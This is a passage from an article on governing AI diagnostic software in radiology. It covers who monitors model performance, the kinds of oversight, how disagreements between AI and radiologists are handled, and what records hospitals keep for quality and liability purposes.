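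Almost everyone could name the person responsible for a report, but few agreed on who should check that the software still worked. Suggestions included the department, a national body and an independent evaluator. One American radiologist's hospital relied on vendors to report performance because it lacked the resources to measure it. A British radiation oncologist said that setting up governance took so much work that later monitoring became an afterthought, whereas a staff member doing the same job would face audits and appraisals.

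Holding radiologists responsible for the reports they sign does not make anyone responsible for finding patterns of error across reports. If an update makes a model miss more small pneumothoraces, each radiologist may see only one or two of the errors, and the pattern will appear only when someone combines their cases. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish three kinds of oversight: real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one report; systemic oversight, which looks for trends across many cases; and compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. A hospital could assign systemic oversight to a clinical safety officer and set aside time for it, but Beger and colleagues note that most radiology departments lack the staff and infrastructure for this kind of monitoring.

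Hospitals also need a rule for disagreements between AI and radiologists. One British radiologist told Ganesh and colleagues about cases where AI reported a bleed, a radiologist decided there was none, and the treating clinician could see both results. In one case the clinician insisted that the radiologist phone a neuroradiologist at another center in the middle of the night to confirm there was no bleed. A local policy could specify who sees the AI's output, who makes the final decision, and when a disagreement justifies waking a specialist.

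### Records of what the reader saw

Deciding who was at fault requires more than the final report. For the wrongly excluded pneumothorax, the record should show the model's exact output, the software version and the threshold. For the deferred consolidation, it should show how the deferral appeared on screen and whether the radiologist responded to it. For the free air, the hospital needs the list of findings that the installed version covered on that date and a record of what it told staff about them.

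A radiologist may struggle to prove that they read the scan before seeing the AI's result unless they saved a time-stamped first opinion before that result appeared.

Record-keeping practices seem to vary. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions store AI findings permanently with the images, and it lists false positives as another source of stress for radiologists. If a radiologist dismisses a marked lesion that turns out to be cancer, the stored mark is damaging evidence. The archive also contains all the false alarms that the radiologist was right to dismiss, which could support a defense based on the software's error rate. A hospital that stores only the disputed cases would lose that evidence. It also couldn't calculate how often the model was wrong on the hospital's patients, which it needs to know even if no one sues.
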